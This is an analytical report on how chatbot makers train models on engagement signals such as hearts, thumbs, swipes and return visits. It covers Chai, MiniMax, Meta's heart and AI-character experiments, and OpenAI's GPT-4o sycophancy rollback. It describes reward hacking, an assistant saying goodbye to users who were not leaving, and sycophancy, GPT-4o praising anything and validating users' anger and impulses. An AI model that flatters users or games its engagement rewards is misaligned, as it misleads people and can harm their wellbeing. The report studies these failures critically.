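Chai kept the same basic method but scaled it up. In the January 2025 Latent Space interview, Beauchamp said that the app generated 16 candidates for each message and used a reward model to choose among them. He gave the example of a simple reward model that predicts whether the user will respond. Because the reward model can't score a reply until it is complete, Chai shows each reply all at once, while many chatbots show theirs word by word.

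The company had also changed how it selected models. It put each new model in front of about 5,000 users and asked for ratings, which took around three hours, instead of waiting thirty days for retention figures. Chai's main measure became an Elo score, a chess-style ranking based on users' choices between two replies. The faster tests let a small team evaluate 20 to 50 models a day, so user feedback could influence model selection far more than a monthly test could. Beauchamp acknowledged a weakness of such ratings. He said he could make any language model "20% funnier" by training it to swear, and asked whether that was a real improvement or a superficial one.

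Chai Research lists reinforcement learning on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, among its recent work. It describes its RLHF models as optimized for user retention but doesn't say what behavior it rewards. The company claims that *blending*, in which randomly chosen models take turns answering the same user, improved retention by 30%. Its *Applied Research* names engagement and monetization as the metrics that improve when the company's AI does.

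Character.AI has disclosed much less. In August 2024, the company said it would rely more on other developers' models and put more resources into *post-training*, the stage at which user signals would normally enter (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025), a summary of a company post, reports that training for the company's own Kaiju models included reinforcement learning based on user feedback. That feedback could be stars, swipes, or the opinions of invited testers. The company has also bought training data from contractors, according to *Character.AI Joins Forces with Pareto.AI to Improve Conversational AI Models*.

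By contrast, according to *Character.AI* (2026), an older set of personal research notes, the company's official position is that users' stars influence which replies a character gives but don't change the underlying model. Both accounts could be true if a rating doesn't affect the model immediately but joins a later batch of training data, or if the company's practice changed. It is unclear from the notes whether ratings are used in retraining. The company's privacy policy doesn't settle this either, because permission to train on chats doesn't show that swipes are used as rewards.

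MiniMax explains in more detail how it trains its role-play model M2-her. The training signals it describes come from a large team of paid annotators who chat in the real app as stand-ins for users, although its account opens with users who "vote" by regenerating a rushed scene or lingering over a poignant reply. The annotators regenerate replies, like or dislike them, and stay for longer or shorter sessions. MiniMax then removes differences due to the annotators' habits or the time of day, discards signals attached to low-quality text, and trains the model with reinforcement learning.

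MiniMax says it cleans the data because models trained directly on raw ratings or session lengths learned to imitate controversial or clickbait content, or became bland and repetitive. Even with cleaned data, models often began to overfit by the second pass, so the company stops training early if replies become less varied. It also found that time spent in a session predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns predicted it poorly. This is another reason to doubt message counts as a measure of satisfaction, although the company doesn't publish the figures or explain how it measured satisfaction.

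Until mid-2024, MiniMax selected models mainly through A/B tests of session time, number of turns and how long people remained users. Unexpectedly, longtime users often rejected a new model because their favorite character no longer sounded the same. Some complained on social media or switched back to the old version. The tests therefore partly measured what users were used to, and a better model could lose. MiniMax eventually built a way to test models only on characters that were new to the user.

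Replika lets users vote on replies, but its makers have not published work comparable to Chai's or MiniMax's on how those votes affect its current models.

Two accounts that don't identify an app describe the most direct training on ordinary users. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, by engineers who don't name their company, describes using swipes both as examples of good replies and as preference pairs. The engineers report hundreds of billions of tokens of such data a day. They also describe reward models that predict how many more turns a user will take and whether the user will return the next day or week. They call retention-based rewards experimental and say A/B test results may not be final.

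Kaon says it rewarded its models for the time users spent reading, whether they kept chatting and whether they came back, after correcting for long or padded replies. By its own figures, users sent 22.7% more messages, and retention rose by 5.9% on day 1, 9.2% on day 3 and 14.6% on day 7. The company doesn't publish the data or the size of the groups. It also reports that models whose individual replies scored best in offline comparisons often did no better than average at bringing users back.

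## What happened when Meta trained its assistant to earn heart reactions?

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI to earn more hearts, then tested them on real users. Unlike Kaon, they published the size of their test groups and described what went wrong. Hearts rose by up to 28%, but the version with the largest increase also started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

### Why hearts?

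Only one message in a thousand receives a heart, but a product of Meta's size still collects many. At that rate, 100 million messages yield 100,000 hearts, which is how many the team used for training.

Hearts were also more closely associated with retention than thumbs-up were. New users whose heart ratio was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. If 20% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean about 21.3% do.

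This is only a correlation. People who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and also come back more, in which case getting a less enthusiastic user to give a heart would not improve retention. Ten points is also a very large difference when the average is 0.1%. If the ratio is the share of replies that got a heart, the best result in the live test was a gain of 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, a gain that small would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

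### Predicting a heart

The team trained a reward model, which it called P[Love], on a million conversations. Hearts were so rare that a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting that there would be none, so the researchers raised their share of the training data to 10%. Training made this quantity small:

$$-\big[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the reply got a heart and 0 if it didn't, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a heart.

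Unlike Chai's regenerations, hearts don't come with a rejected reply. Han and colleagues tested whether this mattered using a public Anthropic dataset of people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. They randomly deleted one reply from each pair and labeled the other 1 if people had chosen it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the pairs, and the gap almost disappeared with more than 100,000 examples.

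However, real hearts depend heavily on the point the conversation has reached. A reward model can predict them partly by recognizing the moments when people tend to give hearts, whatever the quality of the reply. This serious problem did not arise in the experiment because the researchers deleted replies at random. Every prompt was equally likely to get a 1 or a 0, so the reward model could learn nothing from the prompt alone.

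P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how much each version had changed the heart rate in live tests. Ten is a small sample, but the true correlation is probably still above 0.8. A developer could therefore use P[Love] to guess which of several models would earn the most hearts before showing any of them to users. The score may not stay reliable, however, once a model is trained to maximize it.

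The researchers found that the replies that earned hearts included encouraging messages, warm endings to conversations, and factual answers that seemed correct. The reward model learned the first two much better than the third. For example, it gave a high score to a pep talk in street slang that told the user the thug life "ain't the whole book". But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

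### Three rewards at once

A chatbot trained only to earn hearts might become charming and useless, so Han and colleagues combined the heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They adapted a method that Meta researchers had published the year before. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, gave each goal its own prompts and reward model. One version of their method is rejection sampling with a filter: before picking the best reply, the developer discards any that break set rules or stray too far from the starting model. Each training step combines the goals like this:

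$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \sum_{l} \rho_l \, g_l$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's parameters, $g_l$ is the change that would improve its performance on goal $l$, $\rho_l$ is the weight of that goal, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

The earlier work already included "engagement intent" among its goals. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on real interactions to predict whether a user would respond favorably to a reply, and used its scores to build a reward model. The chatbot's engagement score rose from 0.50 to as much as 0.81. But that score came from the same classifier used to build the reward model, so the result didn't show how real users would react.

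Han and colleagues tested three versions, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version. They made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate version and 23% in the aggressive one.

### The live test

The rates of heart reactions in this table come from an A/B test with a million messages per group. The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

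| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

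The 28% increase means the share of messages that got a heart rose from 0.1% to 0.128%, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. But training changed how the assistant wrote all its messages, including the 99.87% that still got no heart.

The margins of error are wide. The researchers calculated that the aggressive version raised hearts by between 19% and 37%, and the moderate version by between 1% and 19%. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent. Some users give many hearts and most give none, so a few frequent givers in one group could shift its total. The aggressive version's gain is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for this, but the moderate version's might not.

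P[Love] predicted the order of the three models correctly but overestimated the gains. The average score it gave rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one.

The researchers reported that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them have a clear meaning. In the standard method, the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two replies' scores into the probability that people prefer the first.

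Meta's helpfulness model scored the baseline 0.25 higher than the aggressive version. If Meta trained that model in the standard way, people judging helpfulness would typically prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time ($\sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$), where 50% would mean no difference. They would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. The aggressive version was therefore noticeably less helpful overall, but most people wouldn't have spotted the difference from a single reply.

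Han and colleagues also found that the heart reward tended to conflict with safety, perhaps because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. The share of unsafe replies rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and by 1.3 in the aggressive one, which gave hearts three times the weight. The safety reward was still part of the training and may have kept the heavier weight from doing more damage.

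### Goodbye, sending love

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. They didn't get longer, because the team had made sure P[Love] scores barely depended on length.

The assistant also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as a way of saying goodbye, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. The reward model learned this pattern, so training pushed the assistant to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version answered each message with another goodbye and more good wishes. This is reward hacking, because a heart at the end of a good conversation reflects its quality, and saying goodbye early doesn't improve the conversation.

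Both versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A reward for getting the user's next message would encourage more questions. For example, classifiers trained on BlenderBot's logs scored replies higher when they sought information.

Han and colleagues say that only the aggressive version showed reward hacking, because the moderate one didn't repeat its goodbyes. That seems generous to the moderate version, which used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and asked as few follow-up questions as the aggressive one. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the moderate version partway through a conversation, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

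Still, the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of the aggressive version's messages containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If each of those extra messages was twice as likely as an ordinary one to get a heart, they would have raised the heart rate by only 2% or 3%, compared with the total increase of 28%. Some farewells don't contain the word, so the real contribution may be larger. But most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone, which is harder to classify as a hack because some users may have liked it.

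Meta's character team later ran into the same problem with thumbs-up, which Nie and colleagues found clustering at the ends of conversations.

### More hearts in emotional conversations

The team used a Llama model to sort the test conversations by purpose. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Hearts had also been most common in these categories in the training data.

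In one example, a user tells the assistant that their day is going badly. The baseline expresses sympathy, offers to listen and ends by asking what's on their mind. The moderate version starts almost identically but ends by reassuring the user that tough times are temporary and offering a list of resources. P[Love] scores the second reply higher. That reply might be better for a person in crisis, who needs the resources, but worse for someone who wanted to talk about a bad day at work.

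Heart reactions don't show which reply helped more, and Han and colleagues did not measure the effects on users. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the people who received the warmer replies felt better a week later or became more dependent on the assistant. An internal review board had judged that the study posed minimal risk, and the researchers analyzed de-identified conversations under the platform's terms of service.

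### The proposed remedies

Han and colleagues' remedy was to try several weights and see which ones caused trouble. This takes little effort and limits the damage, but it also limits the gain in hearts, and someone has to notice the trouble first. They found the goodbyes by reading conversations, a method they acknowledge doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes.

The researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. This would stop a high heart score from making up for a less helpful reply, as it can when the two scores are combined in a weighted mix. The helpfulness model should accept a goodbye when the user is leaving and reject one in reply to a greeting. The researchers also propose cleaner training data, larger reward models, and other signals such as retention or trust.

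Xu and colleagues had already shown that constraints can work. On a set of beginner programming problems without worked examples, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the share their chatbot solved from 51% to 0.2%. With constraints, including a check that ran the code, the share rose to 63%. But it is easier to check whether code works than to detect flattery. A reply that answers a lonely user's question correctly could pass a helpfulness test and still earn a heart because it flatters them.

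## How did Meta optimize its AI characters for engagement?

In the heart experiment, engagement had a small weight next to helpfulness and safety. For Meta's AI characters, it was the main goal. Meta (2024) launched its AI Studio in the US that July, letting people create characters that others could chat with on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Nie and colleagues describe fifteen versions of the model behind such characters, seven from before the launch and eight from the nine months after it. (In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, but existing ones remain active.)

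### One cycle

Each cycle starts with a sample of conversations from real users and internal testers. Filters are supposed to remove identifying information before annotators see the text, but they may miss some. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) reports that contractors said they saw names and phone numbers in conversations with Meta's chatbots, though not necessarily on this project. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see.

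Annotators then compare replies and choose the more engaging one, either in stored conversations or while chatting with a character. They also flag replies that break the character's instructions. People differ a lot about what is engaging. Reward models trained on these choices matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, but matched 71% to 73% of the time on pairs where three annotators agreed.

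The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of stored conversations from its latest batch, but in only 57% of those from the next batch, a month later. So the team kept adding new comparisons and retraining the models.

Next, Meta fine-tunes the model, mostly on replies chosen by rejection sampling. It keeps the best reply to a prompt only if that reply reaches a minimum score. Some candidate replies come from a larger model that Meta considers too expensive to deploy. Meta then uses a little direct preference optimization to fix urgent safety and style problems.

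The last training step is reinforcement learning on single replies. The model receives a fixed conversation and writes only the next message. The team eventually settled on a variant of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several replies to the same prompt and each is judged against the others. In the standard form, reply $i$ gets the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

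where $r_i$ is its score from the reward model and $k$ is the number of replies. Replies with a positive value become more likely.

Training on single replies can't directly reward a tactic that takes ten messages to work, but a live test can favor a model that uses such a tactic. Meta's live test is usually a seven-day A/B test in which the new model and the current one each get 10% of traffic.

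### Breadth and depth

The team measures engagement in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d} \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

In the first formula, $n$ is the number of users in the group, $D$ is the set of periods in the test, and $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ engaged in period $d$ and 0 otherwise. In the second, $S_i$ is user $i$'s total engagement over the test, and $A_i$ (unrelated to the $A_i$ in GRPO) is 1 if that total is above zero.

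Suppose the four users in a group are active on 7, 4, 3 and 0 days of the week and send 70, 14, 6 and 0 messages. Breadth is the average of 7/7, 4/7, 3/7 and 0/7, or 50%. Depth is the total of 90 messages divided by the three users who sent any, or 30.

Nie and colleagues don't say which behaviors they count, so days and messages are guesses. The guesses are probably close, because an appendix mentions "average daily participation" and "total sends" as examples. If so, a user might count as active that day just by answering one of the unprompted messages that some Meta characters send.

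Depth has the same weakness as XiaoIce's turns per session. If the user who sent 6 messages had stayed away all week, breadth would fall to 39% and depth would rise to 42 messages, even though nobody wrote more. A gain in depth is therefore more convincing when breadth doesn't fall.

### The eight public versions

The team reports a gain for seven of the eight versions released after launch. The table shows the change in engagement from the previous model, with margins of error rounded to one decimal place. The last two columns show how often the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's.

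| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward model, user traffic | Reward model, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (Sep 2024) | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
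| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (Mar 2025) | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six versions clearly improved at least one measure, while version 8's gain was within the margin of error. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth (version 14) and 19.4% in depth (version 13). If all the changes compounded, breadth would rise by about 21% and depth by about 74%. The lasting effect could well be smaller, because users may spend a week exploring a new model and then lose interest.

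Both better replies and pictures contributed to the gains. In version 9, characters began to draw pictures on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over text-only versions. In version 10, they also began to send pictures unprompted, and the team credits these with much of that version's gain.

### Version 12

Version 12's win rate with the reward model reached 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version, but engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. On internal traffic, the win rate dropped to 43.7%, meaning that the reward model usually scored the old version higher.

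Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model overrated. The team noticed heavy emoji use in version 12 and changed its annotation guidelines and training data. It also decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning.

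The team's own results offer little support for the 65% limit. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and raised depth by 18.2%. The gap between the two win rates better explains version 12's failure, since that version had by far the largest gap, although a single failure is weak evidence for a rule.

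### Why user signals stayed out of reinforcement learning

Alongside the reward models based on annotators' choices, the team trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up largely matched the main reward model's results on which versions were better. They also rose between versions 7 and 12, so training for annotators' preferences was already producing replies that scored well on these signals. But because the predictions rose right up to version 12, they may not have detected that version's failure either.

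The team found four biases that made the user-signal models unsafe as direct rewards:

- **Delayed feedback.** Suppose a user asks a chef character for a dinner idea, and the character asks what's in the fridge. The user answers without rating the question, then gives the full recipe a thumbs-up. A model trained on such ratings learns to prefer long answers to useful questions.
- **Endings.** As with hearts, users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to thank and flatter them.
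- **Different uses.** The balance of positive and negative ratings varies between, say, romantic role-play and image requests. A model can therefore predict ratings by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
- **Earlier messages.** If a joke three messages ago put the user in a good mood, the model may credit the latest reply for it.

These biases probably aren't equally dangerous in reinforcement learning. If a reward model gives higher scores to romantic conversations or cheerful users, it adds the same bonus to every reply to a given prompt, and GRPO removes that bonus by subtracting the average score. The bias would matter only if a reply could change the apparent type of conversation, for example by turning a request for a picture into flirting. A bias toward flattery or long answers remains after the subtraction because it raises the scores of some replies to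 a prompt more than others.

The team did use two of the five models as extra scores in rejection sampling, where a biased score can only affect the choice among replies that existing models already write. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model can keep moving toward whatever the score overrates. A small bias could still accumulate over many cycles of rejection sampling.

The team thus kept annotators' judgments as the main reward and used users' engagement to judge which versions were improvements. It also used engagement to choose training methods. It adopted GRPO after a test in which GRPO raised engagement breadth by 1.5% compared with the previous method. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, instead of older ones, raised engagement depth by 10.6%.

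### Changes in tone and ability

The share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, and the share that violated a character's instructions fell from 27% in version 2 to 6% in version 8. The model also began to repeat certain phrases, with "OMG" appearing in 4.1% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team then built a filter that reduced repetitive phrases by 60%.

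The evidence on emoji is contradictory. Nie and colleagues describe a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, but their appendix shows emoji in only 16% and 17% of those versions' replies, down from 28% in version 1. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emoji from the reward model, yet the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning. This happened because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

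Unnecessary refusals on internal traffic rose from 20% in version 1 to 29% in version 5, then fell to 15% in version 15. On user traffic, they fell from 49% in version 9 to 20% in version 15, according to the paper's appendix, but the main text gives a final figure below 5%. Company policy affects which refusals count as unnecessary. In an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report, archived by the AI Incident Database, people familiar with the decision said that Meta had loosened its rules to make its bots as engaging as possible. One change allowed explicit content in romantic role-play.

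Performance on general tests was mixed. The table compares two versions with Meta's baseline, a Llama model of the same size.

| Test | Llama 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |

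General knowledge recovered, but programming ability got worse. Few people ask AI characters for help with code, so the loss would hardly affect engagement, and a team that chooses models by engagement has little reason to correct it.

### Predicting engagement before a live test

Live tests limit how many models a company can compare. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta tried to predict the results of such tests for an unnamed assistant. They trained a classifier to estimate whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. They then had each candidate model reply to 4,832 stored prompts and compared the classifier's average score for those replies with the current model's average.

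By itself, the classifier confidently predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, always when one model belonged to a more capable tier than the other. Some users may return quickly because the first answer failed, but Li and colleagues don't establish the cause. Adding the tier and other information about the models removed all 31 errors. The combined method identified 58 of the 68 clear changes in engagement, but it also predicted 17 changes that the live tests couldn't confirm.

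Meta uses these predictions to choose among training checkpoints and adjust system prompts. It does not use them as a training reward, and it still decides what to launch based on seven-day live tests. But the method lets it select for predicted engagement among many more candidates than it could test on users.

### What more engagement did to users

Nie and colleagues describe their aim as providing "social value", but none of the 34 metrics in their full table of results measures users' welfare. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the users who produced a 19.4% gain in depth felt less lonely, slept less or saw their friends less often. It is also unclear whether any were minors, since Meta paused teenagers' access to its characters only in January 2026 (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

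In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival app, and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and heavier users at the follow-up reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. The indirect link between early use and later well-being, through later use, was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. It may not be causal, because the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey, and unhappy people may turn to chatbots more.

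Meta's tests could separate these explanations, because Meta assigns users to models at random. Surveying both groups about their well-being would show whether the more engaging model made people better or worse off. Seven days is probably too short for such an effect to appear, so Meta would have to keep the groups on different models for months.

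## How have user ratings and return visits shaped ChatGPT?

Meta caught its assistant's stray goodbyes in a test on a limited number of conversations, but OpenAI recognized a comparable problem only after releasing an update to everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly complained that it praised almost anything they typed. For example, it saw potential in a joke proposal for a cafe that would serve soggy cereal. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

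Some of this sycophancy was harmless, such as the silly praise, but OpenAI later wrote that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. A longer post on May 2 describes the training.

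OpenAI wrote that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own before the company combined them.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may each have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said the thumbs reward had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI did not explain what the primary reward measures.

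Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a reply's total reward is

$$R = w_p r_p + w_u r_u$$

where $r_p$ is the primary reward, $r_u$ is the thumbs reward, and $w_p$ and $w_u$ are their weights. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points above the candid one.

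| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Candid reply's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

If a team starts with the weights in the first row and shifts a tenth of the weight from the primary reward to thumbs ratings, the candid reply still scores higher, so the change would pass a test on its own. If the team makes two such changes, training favors flattery. These numbers are invented, and new data or memory would act less directly than a change in reward weights, but a team could approve each change separately in this way and still end up with a sycophantic model.

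OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by training the update again without the reward based on them and comparing the two models. It has not published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI described four kinds of checks that it ran before releasing a ChatGPT update.

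| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harms by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the launch |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model feels to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
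| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The A/B test was also a poor independent check, because it counted thumbs ratings and OpenAI had trained the update to earn good ones. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too, so that more flattery looks like an improvement.

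The company launched despite its testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later said this was "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a fuller account of that decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of the update, kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

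OpenAI thus used return visits to choose between models, which could favor a clingy model even if it never used them as a training reward. It is less clear how much the visits mattered, because the reporters don't give the size of HH's advantage. Users also preferred HH's replies, so it might have been chosen without the extra visits.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees' account makes the launch look less like an oversight.

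The rollback returned users to GG, the version from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. The April 25 update therefore doesn't fully explain the problem, which had started earlier.

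OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction also depends on how it measures satisfaction. If it used how often people return, HH would have scored well. A useful measure would have to distinguish people who return because earlier advice worked from people who return for more praise.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on users' preferences, which may be one reason the earlier version was sycophantic. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that an internal shift toward user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, republished a longer version of the article that describes the method. ChatGPT showed people two replies to choose between millions of times a day,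 and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this *local user preference optimization*, or LUPO. Ana's choice between two drafts to her landlord would be one such comparison.

Side-by-side choices avoid one weakness of heart and thumb ratings, because the user's mood and the stage of the conversation are the same for both replies. But the user still has to judge on the spot. If Ana asks whether she is right to be furious with her friend, she can tell at once which reply is more pleasant to read, but she won't know for weeks which advice was better. A reward model trained on many such choices would learn to recognize pleasant replies more easily than good advice.

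According to the Journal's sources, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Some of that gain could have been real, since clearer or friendlier answers are useful to people and science tests don't measure those qualities. Still, the engineers couldn't assume that a higher win rate meant a more capable model.

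Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked GPT-4o so much, according to people who worked on it. One of them described the effect on engagement as more than statistically significant, calling it "a 'wow' bump". This is weak evidence for the size of the effect, because the company saw it on dashboards of daily active users (the number of people who use ChatGPT on a given day), and that number also rises with publicity and new features. The Journal's reporters don't cite an A/B test.

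In its two posts, OpenAI presented side-by-side preferences as part of its release tests and didn't mention LUPO. But it said its rewards take into account whether users like an answer, which is consistent with the Journal's account. If that account is right, the thumbs reward in April strengthened an existing pressure toward answers users like.

### The users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which the company said was less effusively agreeable and used fewer unnecessary emoji. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main improvements. Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user, whose Reddit post got 10,000 upvotes, as saying that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the old model back, and paying subscribers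 regained access.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Its announcement, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, noted that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That percentage understates how many people would have liked to keep GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. Even 0.1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025 would be 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted again, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

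The protests show that people were attached to GPT-4o, but not whether it was good for them. Someone it had helped through depression and someone who depended on its approval would both object to losing it. The attachment also makes later tests harder to interpret, because people used to constant validation may at first rate a more candid successor badly, as MiniMax's longtime users often did with new models. A company that relies on current users' ratings could then struggle to remove sycophancy it had trained in by accident.

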